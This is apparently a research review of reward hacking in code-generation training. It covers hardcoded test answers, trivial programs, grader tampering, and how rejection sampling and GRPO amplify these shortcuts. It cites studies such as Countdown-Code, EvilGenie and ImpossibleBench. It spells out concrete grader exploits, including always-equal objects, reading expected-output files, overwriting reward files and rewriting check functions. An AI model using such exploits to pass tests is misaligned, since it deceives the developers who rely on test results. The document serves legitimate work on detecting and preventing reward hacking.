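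This is harmless if the developers only want correct answers. If they want the model to learn programming, they are rewarding the wrong skill, because the model practices arithmetic and never writes a program that computes the sum. A model that calculates first and prints afterwards will also run out of tokens on large enough problems. Lin and Xu point out that working through a loop in text takes more tokens with every repetition, while a program for the same loop takes a few dozen tokens however often it repeats.

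In tool-integrated reasoning, a model runs code and reads the result before it gives a final answer. No published study seems to measure how often that code only prints an answer the model has already found.

The closest available figures come from prompting models rather than training them. In *Can LLMs Reason in the Wild with Programs?*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models to solve reasoning problems by writing programs. Many of the programs were what the researchers call trivial programs, which put the reasoning in comments and returned the answer directly, or stored it as a constant. The researchers measured accuracy twice, first counting every correct answer that came with a program, then only those that came with a non-trivial program. ReClor contains multiple-choice questions from law and business school admission tests, and FOLIO contains formal logic problems.

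| Model | ReClor, any program | ReClor, non-trivial | FOLIO, any program | FOLIO, non-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 24.4% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.7% | 71.1% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

By this measure, of the correct answers these models gave with a program, between 12% and 36% on ReClor had a trivial program, and almost none on FOLIO did. A likely reason is that code can test a formal argument but can do little with a reading-comprehension question, so a model that has to write a program anyway puts its answer in one. The numbers are rough because Yang and colleagues classed a program as trivial if it resembled a reference program too little, so an unusual but genuine program would count as trivial too.

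A model can also guess the answer itself and use code only to check it. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-4o-mini attempting it with 1, 4, 6 and 12. The model kept guessing expressions, such as (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, and used code only to check them (this one gives 25). GPT-3.5, an older model, solved the puzzle by writing a program that searched through the orderings and operators. Telling models to answer with code didn't help, because they often wrote more guess-and-check code, and they succeeded no more often than with text alone.

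*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, deals more directly with hardcoding. It reports that models frequently write text-like code with the answer hardcoded, but doesn't give a rate. In the CodeSteer system, a small model guides a larger one, helped by a script that checks the larger model's code for loops, searches and other signs of computation. Removing the script lowered the average score on 37 tasks from 86.4 to 77.3.

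For models trained to use tools, the evidence is indirect, and much of it suggests that the code contributes. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 mathematics cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the code's output contradicted the model's reasoning. Code that merely prints the reasoning's conclusion can't contradict it, so in those cases the code had presumably computed something. The models kept their own answer in over half of the conflicts. In one example, the code correctly gave 17 and the model answered 18.

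*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested directly how much running code contributes. After a model had solved one step with a program, the researchers kept the whole history but told the model it could no longer run code. It could still reread its earlier program and revise its answer up to three times, but this brought little benefit. On that benchmark, at least, the gain came from running the code.

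Lin and Xu's results are harder to interpret. Their model, trained on mathematics with a Python interpreter, wrote about 4,000 tokens before its first program and ran code an average of 1.3 times per problem. This fits a model that reasons in text and runs code for a last calculation or check, but the counts don't show whether the code did a useful check or only printed the answer. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports the number of calls, the length of the code and the share of problems with at least one call, which also don't show whether the code computed the answer.

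Rewarding a model for using code can lead it to write code that does nothing. *CodeDance* (2025) describes a reward that reinforced every successful tool call, after which the model sometimes wrote code containing only comments. Lin and Xu favored early use of code only among correct answers, and limited the incentive so that it could never outweigh correctness. The model then wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens, and the average number of runs rose to 3.3. Lin and Xu read many samples and found no trivial code written to satisfy the incentive.

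*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a method that researchers could adapt to measure the missing rate. The method cuts a model's reasoning short at different points and checks whether the model can already give an answer that passes. When the prompt leaks the answer, a model that exploits the leak passes from the start, while one that solves the problem passes only near the end. Cutting the reasoning just before the first program would show how often the model had the answer by then.

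To teach programming, developers can ask for a function and choose its inputs after the model has finished writing it. The model can still do mathematics beforehand and may return a formula instead of a loop, which is a real solution if the formula works for every valid input.

### A sealed grader, step by step

A sealed grader gives the program an input, receives an output and allows no other contact. The short textbook grader in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is far from sealed, because it leaves the test file where the program can read it. *Multi-step SWE* comes much closer, and although it is a benchmark, a training system could use the same design. During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers with submissions meant to earn reward without doing the work, and they added a check after every attack that succeeded.

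After the agent stops, the grading system copies the agent's workspace into a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files, and rebuilds the software there from source instead of using any program already built in the workspace. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this separation. It copies only a specified list of task outputs and warns that too broad a list can bring in tampered files along with the legitimate ones. It also has a model attempt the converted task to check that the separation hasn't made it unsolvable.

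Next, the verifier starts the program and supplies the inputs. For f, it sends 37 to a process that contains the program but none of the answers. The *Multi-step SWE* optimization tasks generate their inputs at this stage and use different ones for checking correctness and measuring speed, because a submission can store its outputs and return them when an input repeats. An attack on the task for BoringSSL, a cryptography library, did this and made an encryption function appear to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call.

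The grader keeps the expected outputs in a separate process, because a program that shares the grader's Python process can inspect its variables and find the answer, 329. Separate processes are not enough if the program can still read the files that hold the expected outputs. In a task to build tools for the Go programming language, one attack passed 62 of 133 cases by opening those files by their full path. The task's verifier now runs the submitted code under a user account with few rights, and only the administrator account can read the expected outputs.

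The grader then compares the results. For a function, it should use the returned value and not printed text. If the test software prints "3 passed" on the same channel as the program's own output, the program can print that line itself. A returned value needs care too, because Python lets an object define what counts as equal to it:

```python
class Match:
    def __eq__(self, other): return True

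def f(n): return Match()
```

An ordinary test such as `f(37) == 329` now passes for every n. To prevent this, the software running the program should accept only plain data, such as a number or a string, and pass it to the grader for comparison. Most tasks in *Multi-step SWE* ask for larger pieces of software, so the verifiers check results at an external interface such as the command line, a network protocol or a file format.

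The submitted code must not be able to write the reward either. In an early version of a file-server task, a submission left a background process running that overwrote the reward file with a 1. The verifier now ends all the agent's processes before computing the reward, and passes the score through a channel the agent can't write to. In a Java task, a submission included its own version of a standard test-running class, which reported every test as passing. Zeng and colleagues fixed this by making Java load the verifier's version first.

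Finally, a run that doesn't finish properly earns zero, whether the build fails, the run exceeds the time limit, or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should. The last rule closes the exit-code loophole in the textbook grader. A program that quits before the first of three tests now earns nothing because it produces no test results.

### Weak tests behind a sealed grader

Sealing the grader hides stored answers, but it doesn't fix weak tests. If a perfectly sealed grader runs f only on n = 10, the program that counts multiples of 15 twice still passes. So does `return 23`, if the model has memorized or guessed the number.

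Sealing also doesn't stop a submission that gets correct outputs from somebody else's code. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, the agent has to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format. In one attack, the submission included the official compiler in a compressed file, unpacked it during the build and wrapped it in a small C program. It passed, and better test cases would not have helped, because the official compiler gives the right outputs. Zeng and colleagues had to examine the submission itself to catch it, and the verifier now looks for the original project's code in every file the agent can write.

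The web-layout task shows how much the choice of tests matters. The agent can see 2 tests of floats, elements that the surrounding text flows around, while the hidden suite has 22. One agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, built an engine that passed every public test but gave floats the wrong size and failed the hidden tests. A sealed grader that ran only the public tests would have given that engine full reward.

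## How does training turn an occasional shortcut into a habit?

Suppose a model hardcodes the answer in 2% of its attempts. A developer who reads thirty of its programs has a slightly better than even chance of seeing no hardcoding. Yet filtering and reward can both raise the rate of hardcoding quickly.

### Four rounds of filtering

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on tasks with visible tests can make hardcoding more common. For example, if a model samples 1,000 programs and 20 of them (2%) are hardcoded, there are 980 honest attempts. If every hardcoded program passes and 20% of the honest attempts pass, the filter keeps 20 hardcoded programs and 196 honest ones. Hardcoded programs then make up 9.3% of the 216 programs used for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that mix, it starts the next round hardcoding 9.3% of its programs, up from 2%.

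| Rounds of filtering | Hardcoded programs | Programs that pass | Honest programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 21.6% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 33.8% | 47.0% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 77.5% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 94.2% | 1.5% |

A developer who tracks only the pass rate sees it climb from 22% to 94%. Meanwhile, the share of programs that solve the task falls from 20% to 1.5%.

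Each round multiplies the ratio of hardcoded to honest programs by five, because hardcoded programs pass five times as often. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the ratio would grow by only a quarter per round, and hardcoding would still be below 5% after four rounds. A real model should also get better at honest attempts as it imitates correct programs, which would slow the growth.

In the master's thesis *Dr. Boot*, Van der Vleuten (2023) trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the MBPP exercises in nine rounds. In each round, the model wrote a program for every exercise, and the system ran it on the exercise's three tests. The system added programs that passed to the training set and replaced those that failed with the dataset's reference solutions. When the prompt showed all three tests, the model ended up hardcoding the answers, with an if statement for each test.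 The thesis doesn't report how often this happened, but it notes that the scores looked impressive.

The remedy was to show the model only the first test and still grade on all three. If a program passed the first test but failed another, the model was asked for a repair and told only that the code was wrong, so the feedback didn't reveal the hidden outputs. In a second dataset, APPS, the example tests overlapped with the hidden ones, so van der Vleuten removed the examples from the training prompts.

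The multiplication in the table can't fully explain the growth here. A reference solution replaced every failed program, so each exercise contributed exactly one program, and a 2% share of hardcoded programs would have stayed at 2% of the training set. The share may have grown because the model always chose the most probable next token, which made a small preference for the if chain enough to produce it every time. Each round restarted from the original model to limit overfitting, but this didn't prevent the habit because the hardcoded programs were in the training data.

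### The same shortcut under GRPO

GRPO's comparison within a group gives each rollout an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes its text more or less probable. For a rollout with reward r:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose three of eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If one of the three passing programs is an if chain of hardcoded answers, the formula gives it the same advantage as the two real solutions.

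On a task that is too hard for the model, seven honest attempts might fail while one hardcoded program passes. The mean reward then drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331, which gives the hardcoded program an advantage of about 2.6, twice as much as in the previous example. Without that program, all eight rollouts would score 0, every advantage would be 0, and the task would leave the weights unchanged. So GRPO reinforces hardcoding most strongly on tasks the model cannot solve, where it has nothing else to reinforce. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The hardcoded program's advantage is then 0.625 in the previous example and 0.875 here, so it is still larger on the harder task, but by a smaller margin.

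*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

On tasks that the model can often solve, the outcome depends more on which strategy starts out more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by an alignment research group, studies a policy that chooses among three actions. The update to each action is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two actions earn the same top reward, the more probable one therefore gets the larger update, becomes more probable still, and eventually crowds out the other. (Under the filter above, two strategies that passed equally often would keep their shares.)

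The post also compares honest work, which earns an average reward of 0.8 because the model can solve 80% of its tasks, with a hack that always earns a reward of 1. When both start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. When the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first but still moves to the hack with enough further training. With small batches and large updates, a few lucky draws at the start can decide which strategy a run learns. Geodesic stresses that a toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

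### Random and persistent grader errors

A grader that makes random mistakes also rewards some wrong programs, but this doesn't teach a shortcut. Suppose it randomly accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. Correct programs then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Random errors can do more harm in other set-ups, and one Llama model collapsed at 30%.

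With a fixed list of visible tests, the grader accepts a hardcoded program every time, so the model can learn to trigger this error reliably. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and persistent errors by planting them in a grader for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, their two models went from about 20% to about 90% correct. Moderate random errors mainly delayed this improvement. A grader that rejected correct answers in one common format also mainly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

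Persistent false positives did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy under a correct grader. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while the model rewarded for "python" wrote a block of Python-like code and made up the code's output.

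To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger appeared before training and whether responses containing it were then better or worse than average by the true reward. Triggers that came with worse answers led to collapse if they were common, but usually became rarer and did no harm if they were rare. A hardcoded program is never truly correct, so these results suggest that its starting frequency matters a great deal.

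Gupta and Joshi also report that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. If that carries over to code, a grader may not have to catch every hardcoded program to keep hardcoding from spreading. However, the evidence comes from a single trigger on an arithmetic task.

The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one with a grader that accepted them only on one side of it. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it went worse. Using a correct grader on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had stalled, but the runs that collapsed needed it on every second step.

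### Countdown-Code and a small share of bad examples

Training data that nobody suspects can affect how often a model takes a shortcut at the start. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with number puzzles like the earlier one of making 105 from 3, 5, 7 and 25. The model receives two files. One holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the other holds the function that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can change either.

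The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check accepts the returned solution. The researchers computed the true reward from the original numbers and target, and did not use it for training. They counted a rollout as reward hacking if its proxy reward was 1 and its true reward was 0. In this environment that means tampering, but they also measured hardcoding later in the study.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. The model had not been asked to hack, but it sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find an expression. The filter kept those solutions because they passed.

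The researchers first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and two of them learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the contaminated examples before running GRPO again:

| Model | Hacking after GRPO alone | Hacking after contaminated examples and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | about 60% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | peak of 80–90% |
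| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | no | below 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | no | not sustained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | near zero |

(The 96% is for the model's most probable response. With random sampling it was 85%.)

Hacking rates were still close to zero right after the fine-tuning, so a test at that point would have found little. They rose within about 100 steps of GRPO. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking rose, so the models were no longer solving some problems they had been able to solve. The bad examples didn't have this effect on Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers suggest, but haven't confirmed, that this is because its earlier training differed.

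The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, like its teacher, replaced the checking function with one that always returns True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the target instead. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it set the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Seeing too few hacks seems to explain only part of why some models resisted hacking. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets, and the share of hacks changed only how soon it did so. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached 45% to 52%.

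In the first experiment, Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after the model saw nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples. In the later one, it reached 80% after 100 hacks among 2,000 examples. A higher concentration of hacks had more effect than a higher number. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at the puzzle and earned less honest reward. Qwen2.5-3B's results fit this explanation, because it hacked about 60% of the time with no examples and only 19% after a set that was 95% honest.

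#### From tampering to hardcoding

The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, with up to three visible tests each, and on these the models hardcoded answers. For an exercise about sums of squares, Qwen3-8B returned 6 if the list was [1, 2, 3], 14 if it was [1, 4, 9], and 0 otherwise. For an exercise about finding a number's largest divisor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returned 1, with a comment explaining that this made the test pass.

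Another language model judged which programs were hacks. The rates below are shares of the programs that passed the visible tests:

| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCodeDataset, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was still at 3% on HumanEval after fine-tuning, so nearly all of its increase came during GRPO. The judge, which was told not to count ordinary bugs, had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

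Since none of the puzzle hacks involved copying expected outputs, the models had apparently learned something more general than one trick. But the new prompts closely resembled the old ones. Both sets presented a solution file and a test file, asked the model to return both, and told it that only passing the test would earn a reward. The results therefore show that the habit carries over to new exercises in a familiar format, but not how often these models would hardcode when simply asked to write a function.

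#### What reduced the hacking

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but they affected legitimate solutions differently. Removing the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the true reward reached 0.78, the highest of any condition. This method requires checking every example reliably, but only once.

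Adding a prohibition to the prompt also stopped the hacking, but the stricter of two wordings reduced the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the loophole is allowed, lowered the true reward early on, and the reward only partly recovered.

Lowering the reward for a detected hack worked better, and the true reward kept rising. With larger penalties, hacking fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. Hacks are easy to detect in this environment because each one changes a file, which a simple comparison reveals. That comparison would not reveal an if chain, which changes only the file the model is supposed to write.

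The GRPO formula also limits what such a penalty can do. For example, a hack might earn 0.25 instead of 1. If two honest solutions in the group earn 1 and the other five attempts fail, the hack scores slightly below the average, and training makes it less likely. But if only the hack passes, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, and its advantage is 2.6 again (leaving aside the small reward for correct formatting). On tasks the model cannot solve, the hack therefore still earns the highest reward available.

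### Hacking that retreats and returns

A low rate of hacking early in training can be misleading. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models couldn't see the tests but could rewrite the function that ran them, and no prompt suggested doing so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

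The models began rewriting the test function in the first steps of training. Most of these attempts failed because the models put real checks into the new function and their own programs didn't pass them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models rarely rewrote the function and mostly attempted honest solutions, few of which worked. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This worked, and it was the dominant approach for the rest of training. The same sequence appeared in all five runs of each model.

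By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it could edit the test function and solved 1.2% when it couldn't. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the problem was going away.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. They first tested this with easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct rollouts could count toward each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models. This second test is good evidence for their explanation because it directly changes how much reward honest solutions earn. The result also agrees with the GRPO arithmetic, in which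 a shortcut gains most on problems where nothing else passes.

They also tried to use the model's internal activations to reward honest passes more than hacked ones. They computed a direction in the activations from pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took a shortcut, and this direction closely tracked hacking. They then reduced the reward of rollouts that scored above their group's average along this direction. In the better of two versions, the hacking rate fell to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini's honest solve rate rose to 12.0%.

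### Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the most careful experiment on an ordinary test suite, found no such growth. Zhang trained the same model in two ways on 250 MBPP exercises, changing only the tests that determined the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and each version had five runs of 400 GRPO steps with eight rollouts per group. Zhang preregistered the questions and thresholds for the main analyses before collecting the data.

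The original tests did reward wrong programs, and training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with them than with the extra tests. But the share of false positives (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones) among rewarded programs showed no clear trend, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On 292 held-out exercises scored with the extra tests, the model trained with the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). That interval is well inside the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions had improved on the original model, so the small gap doesn't mean that training had failed in both.

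Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. False positives declined slightly in the DeepSeek model and did not grow in the Llama model. They also did not grow in new 800-step runs with these two models, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of about four points.

This happened even though, in about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO had only wrong programs to reinforce. Why didn't these false positives spread?

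Zhang examined 2,821 false positives from the main model and found that 48% were wrong programs. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Zhang searched for signs of hacking and found none, so the wrong programs had ordinary bugs rather than chains of if statements that return hardcoded answers. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests.

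With five runs, the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap smaller than 1.5 points. On held-out exercises with weak tests, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, so the differences may be noise.

#### An audit before training

Zhang's most useful result for developers is a low-compute way to find weak tests before training. The model writes 16 programs for each exercise, and the developer runs them on both the original and the extra tests. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 40%.

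This score predicted where false positives would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the main model's rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Fixing the tests of the 18 worst exercises would have removed about half of all false positives.

The audit is weakest on hard exercises, where few of the 16 programs pass anything. It can also miss a rare shortcut. If a model hardcodes 2% of its programs, the 16 samples for an exercise will include no hardcoded program 72% of the time. But the 4,000 samples across 250 exercises would include about 80 hardcoded programs, so a developer looking for hardcoding should search the samples as one pool instead of relying on each exercise's score.

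### Why the results differ

Model size may explain the disagreement, but this is unproven because nobody has repeated Zhang's comparison on a large model. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the models that took up hacking had at least 3 billion. But Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after seeing contaminated examples, while the smaller 3- and 4-billion-parameter models in Wu and Tang's study hacked almost completely.

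The length of training explains less, since hacking took hold within about 100 steps in *Countdown-Code* and soon after step 25 in Wu and Tang's runs, while Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps. A very rare shortcut could still take longer to appear, as it does in Geodesic's toy model. In Helff and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, the proxy and true rewards began to diverge at around step 250.

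The models differed much more in how often they earned reward with honest solutions. Zhang's main model wrote programs that passed both sets of tests in about half of its training rollouts, and the two other models did so in more than a third. Wu and Tang's models could solve only one or two percent of their problems by the end. In the filtering example, hardcoded programs would pass twice as often as honest ones if honest programs passed half the time, and fifty times as often or more if they passed only one or two percent of the time.

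The kind of false positive probably matters as much. A bug that one exercise's tests miss is useless on the next exercise, so rewarding it doesn't build a general strategy. Replacing the checking function works on every task, and copying expected outputs works whenever the prompt shows them. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, suggests why this generality could matter. In that model, a strategy of reasoning about the reward can start out rarer and still win if training covers a greater variety of tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly read the wider literature as showing that a grader's errors do the most harm when the model can find and reproduce them.

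On this view, Zhang's results are reassuring about weak tests that reward unintentional bugs, but they offer little evidence about a model that already hardcodes answers and can see the expected outputs. None of these experiments measured that case directly. To do so, researchers would need to start with a model that hardcodes a small, known share of its programs, train one copy on visible tests and another on hidden ones, and measure that share throughout training.

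## How often do models hardcode answers, and on which tasks?

Training can multiply how often a model hardcodes answers, and the size of the increase depends partly on how often the model did so before training. Measured rates range from zero to 44%, and much of that variation comes from the tasks. A model that almost never hardcodes answers when the tests are right may do so often when they are wrong. Many published figures also count other behavior, such as editing the tests or looking up a finished solution, so they can't be used as hardcoding rates.

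### An early estimate from 2021

Austin and colleagues tested Google's language models on the MBPP exercises and checked whether programs that passed the three tests really solved the task. They wrote extra "challenge" tests for 50 of the exercises. The best model solved 33 of the 50 (66%) on the normal tests, but only 29 (58%) when its programs also had to pass the challenge tests, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

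That 12% includes ordinary bugs that weak tests missed, so it is not a rate of hardcoding. In the example the researchers describe, the task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every program the model wrote deleted all occurrences, and the tests didn't catch the error because no test string contained the character more than twice.

Hardcoding happened only "very occasionally". One exercise asked for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, and so on). The prompt showed three tests, and 383 was the only Woodall number in them. The model wrote a program meant to return True for 383 and False for everything else.

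Austin and colleagues didn't count the programs that hardcoded answers, but they had indirect evidence that there were few. The model solved only three more exercises when it was shown all three tests instead of one. If it had often copied answers, seeing the other two tests should have helped much more, because it couldn't copy answers it hadn't seen.

### EvilGenie's clear and ambiguous problems

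Those models had learned only to predict text. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues tested coding agents built on much newer models, and made hardcoding easy. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave the agent a folder containing the problem statement, an empty solution file, a file of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that ran the tests. The agent could read and change all four files. When a test failed, the script printed the expected output. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and didn't tell the agent about them. Each agent had ten minutes per problem.

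They ran three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Problems | Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear | Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 145 clear | Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| 145 clear | Changed or deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| 145 clear | Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
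| 145 clear | Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| 9 ambiguous | Hardcoded answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

On the clear problems, Codex hardcoded once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never. Claude Code wrote a heuristic ten times as often as it hardcoded, so counting both as hardcoding would give a rate of about 23%. Gemini CLI usually deleted the test script only after its solution had passed, and the researchers think it had learned to clean up after itself.

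Hardcoding was far more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where the grader accepts only one of several valid outputs or some tests contradict the problem statement. Sometimes the expected output follows an unstated rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first answer, and sometimes it is arbitrary. When it is arbitrary, even an agent that has solved the problem can pass only by copying the expected output or changing the tests.

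The percentages for ambiguous problems are rough because they represent four, three and two problems out of nine. The researchers recognized two of the nine as ambiguous only while reviewing the agents' runs, and since they mostly reviewed suspicious solutions, this may have raised the rates.

Some programs contain special cases but still calculate their answers. In one problem, the number of decimal places the grader required varied from test to test. One program calculated each answer correctly, then compared it with a list of known values to decide how many digits to print. Gabor and colleagues didn't count this as reward hacking, because the program had done the calculation.

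#### Held-out tests and LLM judges

Gabor and colleagues also compared two ways of finding the hardcoded programs. One flags solutions that pass every visible test but fail a held-out one. The other uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads the problem and the finished program and classifies the approach.

Across all 154 problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hardcoded, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. The three agents wrote 13 hardcoded solutions in total, so comparing visible and held-out results missed six. Three of the six also passed the held-out tests, all on ambiguous problems, which is possible when an agent adds special cases to a program that otherwise works. The other three failed the visible tests because the agent had hardcoded only some of the expected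 outputs.

The best judges did better: on the clear problems, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases of reward hacking and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. On the ambiguous problems, it missed two cases and wrongly flagged two legitimate programs, mostly where people could disagree. These results rest on only 12 cases of reward hacking. People reviewed mainly the solutions that some method had flagged, so the count leaves out any cases that every method missed.

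The held-out tests seem more useful as a training reward than this comparison suggests, because a reward can be withheld without knowing why a program failed. On the clear problems, none of the four hardcoded programs passed all the tests, so none would have earned a reward that required passing them all. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed all the tests and would have been rewarded.

### Tests that contradict the task

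Gabor and colleagues came across faulty tests in an existing benchmark, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created them deliberately for *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified so that the tests contradicted the task. In the running example, where f(10) should be 23, a "one-off" change would make the test expect 24, while a "conflicting" change would keep the correct test and add a second one that expects 24.

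The instructions told the agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that obeys can't pass, so the pass rate measures cheating. To ensure this on the repair tasks, the researchers threw out any altered test that the original developers' fix passed. They could not do this check for the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no reference solutions.

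GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%, and the average across the eight models was 38%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on these tasks that the researchers had only 13 of its cheating runs to classify.

These figures include every way of passing. Zhong and colleagues had another model sort the cheating runs on repair tasks into four methods:

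- editing the tests
- special-casing, which is hardcoding
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything, like the `Match` class earlier
- keeping a record, such as a count of calls, so that the same input can produce different outputs

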